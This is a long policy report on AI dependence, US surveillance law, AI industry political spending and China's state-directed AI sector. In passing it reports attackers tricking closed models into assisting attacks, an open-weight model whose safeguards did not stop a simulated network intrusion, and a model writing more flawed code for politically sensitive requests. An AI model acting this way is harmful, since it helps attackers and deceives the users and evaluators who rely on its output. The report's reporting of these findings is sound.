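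They worry about what happens as AI becomes more important to cyber defence. The order was meant to keep dangerous tools from attackers, but CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, argues that it hurt defenders. Attackers can use open-weight models or trick a closed one into helping them. A country could therefore face AI-assisted attacks while another government's order keeps the country's defenders from using the best tools.

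Washington can also restore access selectively. The exemptions of 26 June went to chosen partners first. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the United States to ask other countries for concessions in return for reliable access. The United Arab Emirates has already agreed to limit its technology cooperation with China as part of a deal for American chips. French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

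### Would the proposed remedies work?

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to plan for the withdrawal of an AI model as they would for a flood or a power cut. Their cheapest proposal is to include the risk in national risk registers and in the continuity plans of hospitals, utilities and other essential services. This can prompt managers to consider what staff would do on the first day without the service, though it would not restore it. They also suggest contracts that require suppliers to give notice before withdrawing a model. Such a clause would help in a commercial dispute, but it would have been useless on 12 June because Anthropic itself had only a few hours.

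Another proposal is for customers to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. A second American supplier would protect a customer against trouble at one company, but not against an order from Washington that covers both. Only the United States and China produce frontier models, so a British ministry that followed the advice strictly would need a Chinese supplier, which few of its security officials would accept. Using a European developer such as Mistral would avoid dependence on either government, but its models are somewhat less capable.

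The open-weight reserve is the most useful of these ideas. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments keep the models' parameters on their own machines and regularly practise switching to those models. Storing a copy matters because the United States has considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models, and a download site can disappear as suddenly as a paid service.

The reserve would be good enough for much routine work, such as sorting security alerts or deciding which patches to install first. It would be weaker against a skilled attacker. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in browser software. It never took full control of the program, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would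 have got worse results from them.

Running such a model also takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3–5 billion, and at that rate 64 chips would cost roughly $2–3 million. A national health service could easily afford that, but many individual hospitals could not, and each installation could serve only a limited number of users at a time. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore propose national or regional computing centres that run models for essential services, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

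For a country with little AI industry, this is a much better use of money than training a frontier model. The cost of hardware and energy for the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, so a government that paid for one competitive model would soon need several times as much for the next. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries would get more protection today from spending on ordinary cyber security than from training any model.

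### What Britain and the European Union are buying

Britain has committed £2 billion to increase its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. It launched a £500 million investment programme for British AI firms in April 2026. In June it published a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which includes £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030. A group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, with release planned for late 2026.

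The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion through a programme called InvestAI. Much of that is supposed to come from private investors, so the figure is a target. The programme would help build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each.

Most of these plans were under way before the June order. They fit fairly well with the advice to run models at home, but they would not put Britain or the EU at the frontier. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. All five European gigafactories together would have fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000.

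The money does not end dependence on the United States either. The chips in both programmes are largely American designs, subject to the same export law that Commerce used against Anthropic. About 70% of the national AI projects that CNAS tracks worldwide have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A ministry that moves from an American cloud to a national data centre gains control over its data and over which model it runs, but it still has to ask an American company, and perhaps the American government, for more chips. An export ban would affect the ministry more slowly than losing access to an American cloud, because the ban would stop new deliveries but leave the installed machines running.

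### From the company to its home government

The events of June gave the US government more control over AI companies, but mostly the power to stop them from doing things. The government could cut off public access to Fable 5 in an evening, but it had no power to make Anthropic build a better model. Its order also briefly barred some of the company's own researchers, who might have helped repair the safeguards. The United States therefore still depends on its companies for the technology, and unpredictable use of government powers may discourage the foreign researchers and customers who help sustain it.

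American control over AI firms makes allies dependent on Washington as well as on the firms. Anthropic can still raise its prices, change its usage policy or have a technical fault, and now the US government can also order it to stop serving customers abroad. A company usually tries not to cut off foreign customers because it loses money when it does. The Commerce Department loses no sales, and it acted in June even though the order was costly for American business.

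One advantage of dealing with a government is that allies can bargain with it. A British minister has little to offer Anthropic that a large bank could not match, but Britain shares intelligence with the United States, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to use such strengths to obtain published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, and exemptions for hospitals and cyber defenders. These promises would be worth having, but they would come from an administration that will not publish its own seven-page framework, and a later president could withdraw them.

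Europe has faced this problem before. Until 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the GPS signal available to civilians, and even after that it could deny the service in a crisis. Although European governments were close American allies, they built their own satellite system, Galileo. They could do that because a navigation satellite works for more than a decade after launch. A frontier model is out of date within months, so an AI equivalent of Galileo would have to be paid for again almost every year.

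## What happens to privacy and democratic integrity when the state buys AI from firms?

US agencies can buy personal data that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to collect, and commercial AI can now read that data cheaply. Much of this is legal. AI companies and their leaders also spend heavily on elections, campaigns use AI to make advertisements, and the government keeps many of its dealings with the companies secret. A law that stopped one of these practices might not affect the others.

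### Warrants and purchases

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search a home, police normally need a warrant from a judge. The judge must find probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime) and specify what police may look for. For decades, courts gave much less protection to information that people shared with a company. Under this "third-party doctrine", police could usually get a customer's bank records without a warrant.

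The Supreme Court has largely abandoned that doctrine for phone location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for a week or more of location records from a phone network. *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026) arose from a robbery in Virginia, after which police asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres of the building. Google searched the accounts of more than 500 million users and eventually gave the police three names. The Court held six to three that getting even two hours of someone's location history from a company is a search, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

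Neither ruling settled whether an agency can buy the same information. Data brokers gather personal data from phone apps, advertising networks and other sources, and resell it. In a 2021 memo quoted by Criminal Legal News, the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it buys. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau buys commercial data lawfully and that the purchases had produced "some valuable intelligence" (Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans’ location data from brokers for investigations* (2026)).

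The border and immigration agencies and the National Security Agency (NSA) have also bought data, according to a Brennan Center (2026) briefing. The Pentagon bought detailed location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide, some of them American. Many users presumably turned on location sharing to find the direction of Mecca.

The safeguards depend on how an agency gets the information:

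| What the agency does | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Makes a company hand over a person's phone location history | Usually a warrant |
| Collects a foreigner's messages under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law | Yearly court approval of its general procedures |
| Searches those messages for an American, in the FBI's case | Approval within the FBI |
| Buys location data from a broker | Payment, and whatever its own rules require |

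Those internal rules are a weak safeguard. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that three of the department's agencies had bought phone location data without following its privacy policies. The intelligence agencies published a framework for commercial data in May 2024, but FedScoop reports that it is unclear whether the framework still applies.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Constitution allows these purchases. *End-Running Warrants*, a student article in a Yale law journal, argues that a purchase on the open market is not "state action", the kind of government conduct the Fourth Amendment restricts, but accepts that people reasonably expect their location records to stay private. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, questions the assumption that the amendment can never apply to a purchase.

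*Chatrie* strengthens Tokson's side. The Court said people do not give up their privacy just by using ordinary phone services. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that it would make little sense for that privacy to disappear because the government paid for the data. A phone that spends every night at one address and every working day at another is also easy to connect to a person. This weakens a separate argument by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), that the data it buys is tied to advertising identifiers instead of phone numbers.

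A court may not settle the question for years. People rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, so few can challenge the purchase. Litigation can also be slow, and *Chatrie* is still in court more than seven years after the robbery.

### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a separate court order for each person. There were 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect the American's side of the conversation too, and the FBI can later search the collection for that American without a warrant.

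Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. A special intelligence court approves the programme a year at a time, and existing approvals remain valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The current approval ends in March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. After that, agencies would generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and they could hardly get one for each of 350,000 people.

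The programme's defenders have a good case for its value. Section 702 contributes to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing, according to the *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee (HPSCI Minority). That figure supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it is weak evidence that the FBI needs to search them for Americans without a warrant.

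The FBI now makes far fewer of these searches. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports a fall from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, followed by a rise to 7,413 in 2025. The smaller number weakens the argument that warrants would overwhelm the FBI, although some searches would still be urgent. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a February 2025 case in which a federal district court became the first to require a warrant for such searches. The case then went to appeal.

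Supporters of renewing Section 702 want Congress to act before the new members elected in November take their seats. One plan is to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that next year's Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, who opposes a renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to winning them (interview in Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In late November the two chambers had not decided whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

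A warrant rule would not protect people in allied countries. The main proposals protect Americans and, in some versions, anyone inside the United States. A German who uses an American email service would remain a possible target, even if the German government had bought its own AI computers to reduce its dependence on Washington.

### When a lawful act becomes mass surveillance

American law regulates how agencies obtain data much more closely than how they use it. Suppose an agency buys a year of location data for everyone in a city, adds public social media posts and property records, and uses an AI model to describe each resident's habits, friends and political views. The agency may not need a warrant at any point under the government's reading of the law, even though most people would call the result mass surveillance.

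A government can promise to use AI lawfully without promising not to use it for mass surveillance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about this difference, because the company wanted a ban on mass surveillance of Americans even where the law allowed it.

The rules for Section 702 could have a similar gap. They limit searches that use a term connected with an American, such as a name or an email address. An AI model that read every message and flagged anything suspicious might reveal just as much about Americans without anyone entering such a term. Whether the limits applied might depend on how government lawyers defined a search.

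In a 2012 case about tracking a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Police could legally follow a suspect through the streets for a month, but it took so many officers that they rarely did. Reading people's records was expensive because it also took many people.

### What it costs to read a million files

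AI companies charge by the token, a word fragment averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an agency has a file of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, on each of a million people. The model has to read 10 billion tokens:

1,000,000 people × 10,000 tokens = 10,000,000,000 tokens

Anthropic's published price for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, is $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Reading the files would cost $10,000. Writing a 200-token summary of each person would add 200 million tokens and $1,000, for a total of $11,000, or about one cent per person. The same job would cost $55,000 with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic prices at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

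Human analysts reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour for each file and 500,000 hours for all of them, a year's work for 250 people. At $100,000 a year each, the analysts would cost $25 million, over 2,000 times as much as the smaller model, and that doesn't include the time to write summaries.

| People covered | Smaller AI model | Human analysts | Analysts needed for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
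| 1 million | $11,000 | $25 million | 250 |
| 340 million, about the US population | $3.7 million | $8.5 billion | 85,000 |

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 to watch a country of 16 million. An American agency would need nearly as many people to read one short file on every resident once. With the smaller model, it could read them all every week for about $195 million a year.

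These figures leave out the cost of the data, secure computers and engineers to combine the records. Anthropic also forbids using its models for mass surveillance, so its prices only indicate the scale of the cost. But an agency could run an open-weight model on its own machines for a similar or lower cost, and no supplier could then refuse to provide the service.

Cheap analysis can also be unreliable. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning an attack, and the model correctly flags 99 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That 1% is 9,999 people, so about 99% of the model's suspects would be innocent. Analysts could reread all the flagged files in about 5,000 hours, which is affordable, but in the meantime the innocent people might face questioning or extra airport checks and never find out why.

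### The June memorandum on surveillance

NSPM-11, the White House directive of June 2026 on military and intelligence AI, bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". That wording does not address surveillance that the law already permits, so a purchase that the FBI's lawyers consider legal would be as acceptable as it was before the directive.

EPIC, the privacy group, objects most strongly to Trump's removal of the framework that came with the Biden memorandum NSPM-11 replaced. The framework prohibited some uses of AI, marked others for extra scrutiny and set minimum steps for managing the risks, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens living in the United States.

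EPIC is right about both omissions, but NSPM-11 leaves room for more detailed rules. It gave officials 90 days to write both a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. The quality of those documents matters more than the memorandum's general promises, and the public cannot read the annex. By its own terms, the memorandum also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

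Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing for the foreign policy think tank CFR, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than EPIC does. He approves of making commanders responsible for how their units use AI, but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry that out. Under the memorandum, the officials who order the surveillance and those who decide whether it is lawful all answer to the president.

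### Political spending by the industry

Companies and their leaders affect democracy more directly when they spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light national regulation of AI over separate state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

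These sums total $210 million and date from early in the election year, so the final midterm totals are probably higher. Companies also lobby between elections. Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million.

AI companies disagree about policy, and Anthropic gave money to a group that opposes much of what Leading the Future wants. Voters may benefit from hearing both sides, but both are funded by fortunes from the same industry, and a hospital harmed by AI-assisted attacks has no comparable fund. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on AI safety. This could deter other legislators from sponsoring similar laws, even if the group never spends anything against them.

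This spending is legal because the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that companies may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Congress therefore has little power to cap it, but can require more disclosure, including from non-profit groups that do not have to name their donors.

### AI-made political advertising

AI-generated political advertising is a different problem, and campaigns are responsible for it even when they use an AI company's product. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to a count the journalism site Nieman Lab reported in November. The 2024 figure was only about $60,000. The 2026 total was still less than 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for all political advertising in the cycle. Republican-affiliated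 groups produced about 90% of the AI-generated advertisements.

Many of these advertisements deceived nobody. Some used AI in place of stock footage, to avoid filming a factory or a wheat field. Others were deepfakes, which are realistic imitations of real people. One showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. Total spending includes both kinds, so it is a poor measure of harm.

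*Fortune* reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them had no label disclosing this. The project could count only the videos it recognised as AI-made, so if labelled videos are easier to recognise, the true share without a label is higher.

No federal law requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI. More than half the states have laws on political deepfakes, but these differ widely and some have failed in court. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one because it restricted too much protected speech. A narrow requirement to label realistic imitations of real people would probably have a better chance in court than a ban, since campaigns could still run the advertisements.

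AI companies could help by building hidden marks into the videos their products make, so that television stations and social networks can detect those videos. This would not cover open-weight models, because their users can remove the marks. Campaigns approve and pay for the advertisements, so a rule that applies to campaigns works whichever model they use.

### Secret agreements

Voters also need to know what the government has agreed with AI companies. The government will not publish its framework for reviewing new models before release, and the full terms of its agreements for AI on classified networks are not public. Surveillance orders can be equally hard to see. In April 2026 the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, asked for the intelligence court's latest Section 702 order to be published within 15 days. It was still unpublished in late June.

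Some of this secrecy is justified, because a hostile state could use the details of a military AI system to find its weaknesses. But limits on the purposes for which an agency may use AI on Americans are policy, and Congress could publish them without describing any system.

Buying AI from companies gives the government a reason for secrecy that it would not have if it built the model itself. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may withhold classified information, and it may separately withhold a supplier's confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, the agency no longer has to show that releasing the business information would cause substantial competitive harm. A contract clause on surveillance could therefore remain secret even if nobody classified it.

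### Does talk of a race protect the companies?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies use competition with China to avoid regulation. If American success in AI is a matter of national security, anyone who proposes a restriction seems to be helping a rival. AI Now finds that opponents used this argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of competition bills aimed at technology companies, and an AI accountability bill. The same rhetoric has since helped the companies win subsidies and other state support.

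The data protection law matters for surveillance because a strict one could have kept much personal information from brokers. However, AI Now's examples do not show that talk of China defeated it. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

The companies can reply that the competition is real, and that a costly rule applied only to American developers could help their Chinese rivals. The rhetoric about that competition also does not always favour the industry. AI Now acknowledges that Washington's limits on chip exports, justified by the same rivalry, angered Nvidia and Oracle because they closed off a large market.

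This reply is much stronger against rules that slow down model development than against privacy rules. A ban on selling Americans' location histories would not make any model less capable, and Chinese companies doing business in the United States would have to obey it too. It could also improve security, since foreign spies can use location histories to follow soldiers or find out where officials live. Congress accepted that reasoning in 2024 when it barred brokers from selling sensitive personal data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, though it still let them sell the data to American agencies.

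### Do private suppliers check the state?

Private companies can resist a government in ways that a state laboratory cannot. For years before *Chatrie*, Google insisted on a warrant for location data, although no court clearly required one. It also objected to 3,000 warrants that judges had signed, saying they were too broad. *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* (Lopez, 2026) reports that police did not pursue 2,500 of those requests. Google later moved location histories from its own servers to users' phones, so it no longer has the records that police used to request.

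Companies can also sue the government and publish information about its demands for data. Anthropic took the Pentagon to court, and one federal judge found that the government had punished the company for its speech, though another court disagreed. Apple publishes a report on the kinds of data that the intelligence court can order it to provide. A government laboratory could not sue the president over an order it objected to, and its employees might have to choose between resigning and leaking information.

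But nobody elected these companies, and they can change their minds. Google created the huge store of location data that made the Virginia search possible. In February 2025 it dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance, despite protests from its employees. Voters had no say in either the ban or its removal. The data brokers are private companies too, and they make money by selling agencies data that a more careful company might refuse to hand over.

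A company's resistance also depends on whose privacy is at stake. Google was protecting its own users, who might have left if it had given their location data to any officer who asked. When a company sells a model to an intelligence agency, the people in the agency's files may never have used the company's products. The company loses little business by ignoring their interests and may lose a contract by defending them. Private suppliers are therefore least likely to restrain the state in the work that most threatens privacy.

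Even a company that fights a surveillance order in court can be forced to comply. In 2008 Yahoo challenged an order under the law that preceded Section 702. The intelligence court ordered it to obey, and an appeals court upheld the decision. The public did not learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company involved.

### What only legislatures can protect

Lopez expects courts to weaken the Fourth Amendment protection in *Chatrie* over time. Judges usually consider a search after it has produced evidence against a defendant, and ruling against the police may mean letting a guilty person go free. The many people whose records the police searched without finding anything are not in the courtroom. A legislature can consider all of them and write a rule before the next search.

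Congress has come close to banning government purchases from data brokers. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, as the digital rights group EFF notes. The Senate defeated an amendment by Rand Paul and never took up the House bill, according to the Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*.

Two Democrats and two Republicans reintroduced the ban in March 2026 as part of a larger bill, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would stop federal law enforcement agencies from paying for personal data about Americans or anyone in the United States, with exceptions. It treats anonymous data as personal if someone could reasonably link it to a person, so ICE's argument about advertising identifiers would fail. The ban would also cover access fees and licences, so an agency could not rent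 a database instead of buying it.

The bill would renew Section 702 until April 2030 with tighter limits. It would require employees to record the reason for every search and agencies to attribute each automated search to the person who caused it. The attribution rule could matter a great deal if AI agents begin searching intelligence files by themselves. A rival bill, the SAFE Act, would require a court order before officials read the content of Americans' messages and would restrict purchases from data brokers, according to Americans for Prosperity's *FISA Reauthorization Bill Introduced With Much-Needed Reforms*.

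Neither bill would fully close the gap between lawful use and mass surveillance, because agencies already hold large amounts of legally obtained data. Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official also writing for CFR, wants Congress to write the memorandum's ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law. That would stop a later president from revoking it, but the ban would still cover only what other laws forbid. To go further, Congress would have to regulate how agencies analyze the data they hold, for example by requiring a warrant before an agency uses AI to build a profile of a particular person in the United States.

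State legislatures can act sooner. Utah generally requires a warrant for data on all the phones in an area, and California restricts the collection and sharing of location data around abortion services. These laws can restrain local police and companies, but states cannot control what the FBI or the NSA buys.

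## Does China's state-directed model serve security better?

The Chinese government can demand more from its AI companies than the US government can from American ones, but it does not build the best Chinese models itself. Those come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which are mostly privately owned. Their models trail the best American models by several months. US limits on chip exports explain much of that gap, so it is a poor measure of how well state direction works.

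### How Beijing steers private companies

The Chinese state supplies less of the country's AI funding than "state-directed" might suggest. In January 2025 it set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), and provincial and city governments also invest. By comparison, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global (2026).

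A small stake can give the state influence over a company. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Investors call such stakes "golden shares".

Officials also influence which chips companies use. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips.

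The Chinese state also supports AI companies by giving them data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won government contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more police surveillance data later released more commercial software. This is some of the best evidence that state direction can strengthen an AI industry, though language models depend much less on police data than facial recognition does.

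### What Chinese law can demand

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing them.

The law also requires the agencies to respect human rights and lets people complain to officials about abuses. But it does not require a judge to approve a request, and it sets out no way to contest one in court. Yahoo lost its American surveillance case in 2008, but it got a hearing before judges. The Chinese law is good evidence of what the agencies can demand, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how often they use Article 7 on AI companies.

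China's main rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have applied to services offered to the public in mainland China since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. Inspectors can make providers explain their training data and how their algorithms work, a power that American officials lack.

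A technical standard from 2024 turned these duties into tests. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It needs another 500 that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics.

These rules do not cover models that companies build for research or the armed forces and never offer to the public. China regulates what citizens can read much more openly than it regulates its army's use of AI.

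### Who supplies the Chinese military?

China calls its policy of drawing on civilian technology for defence "military-civil fusion". Deng Xiaoping began an earlier version in 1978, when the government encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, and Xi Jinping made fusion central to defence policy. Its two main aims are to move civilian technology into the armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and to make the old arms makers compete with newcomers. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their goals appear not to have changed.

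American writers often write as if China has already carried out the policy. Generous and colleagues contrast the Pentagon's difficulties with the "tight integration" between Chinese AI companies and the PLA. Buchanan and Collins write that Beijing has gained an edge by fusing its AI industry with its security agencies, and cite the Pentagon's description of Tencent as a pillar of the policy.

The best public test of this claim is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, then checked a sample by hand. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract,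 the study focuses on the 338 that won two or more.

Of those 338, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies won most of the money:

| Type of supplier | Value of contracts | Share of the three | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
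| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions tied to defence. The only company outside those groups to win 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Most of the newcomers are small, and two-thirds opened after 2010.

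The label "no reported state ownership" can also hide close ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in the company.

The study has serious limits, which McFaul and colleagues set out. It covers no classified contracts, over a quarter of the notices give no price, and a batch from early 2023 is missing. Its broad definition of AI includes virtual reality and smart manufacturing. The researchers also relied on what companies disclosed about their own ownership.

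Within those limits, the evidence supports a weaker claim than "tight integration". The PLA buys from many civilian companies, but these are mostly small specialists, and the old defence groups win the largest contracts. The contracts with a known price totalled $535.5 million over two years, less than half the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract. An earlier CSET study found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were private companies. Both findings can be true, because private companies can make up most of the suppliers and still receive a minority of the money.

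The study doesn't settle how closely the PLA works with the companies that build China's leading models. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that it had helped modernise the Chinese military. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report in November with an annex on Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek.

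A tender that names DeepSeek is weak evidence of a partnership, though, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight and the PLA can download them like anyone else. Chinese military researchers built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama model in the same way, which was not evidence that Meta was working with the PLA. Open-weight models give the PLA access to civilian AI whether or not the developer wants to help.

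*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, reviews thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. American forces were already using Maven for much of this by 2024, although requests for new systems don't prove that the PLA had no older ones.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

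However closely the PLA works with Chinese companies, it can use only the AI that China has, can buy or can steal. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, on an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. In April 2026 the US government's testing office put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

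Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to overturn these estimates in July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing website and app interfaces in tests by the evaluation company Arena. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) also reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking and cost 40% less.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the best American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so that one success does not mean the model could take over a well-protected company.

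Later results also suggest that the gap has narrowed but not closed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking on Epoch AI's index, matches closed models from six or seven months earlier. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about 46 or 47 on a general index in early December, 11 or 12 points below the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

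Some reports make the gap look much smaller. Stanford's 2026 figures put it at 2.7%, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These percentages do not contradict the estimates in months, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close. Four to eight months is a reasonable summary, but it covers only released models, and American companies have held back some of their strongest ones.

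Part of China's progress may also depend on American companies. The House committee finds that much of it comes from capabilities extracted from American models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling a model from Anthropic. If he is right, China can use distillation to stay only a few months behind fairly cheaply, but distillation would be much less useful for taking the lead.

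### Are open-weight models a state strategy?

Companies and governments abroad, including many American businesses, have adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, good and easy to modify. The House committee calls this a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent. It compares the models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to replace it.

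The Chinese government encourages open models, but the companies also have commercial reasons to publish them. For example, a foreign bank that would never send its data to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A customer who has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it if relations with China break down, whereas customers of Fable 5 lost access when Washington restricted it in June. The stronger concern is that a Chinese model may behave differently from an American one in ways that ordinary tests miss. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe flaws in 19% of neutral tests, but in 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an accidental side effect of political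 training rather than sabotage.

### State direction or American chip controls?

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside.

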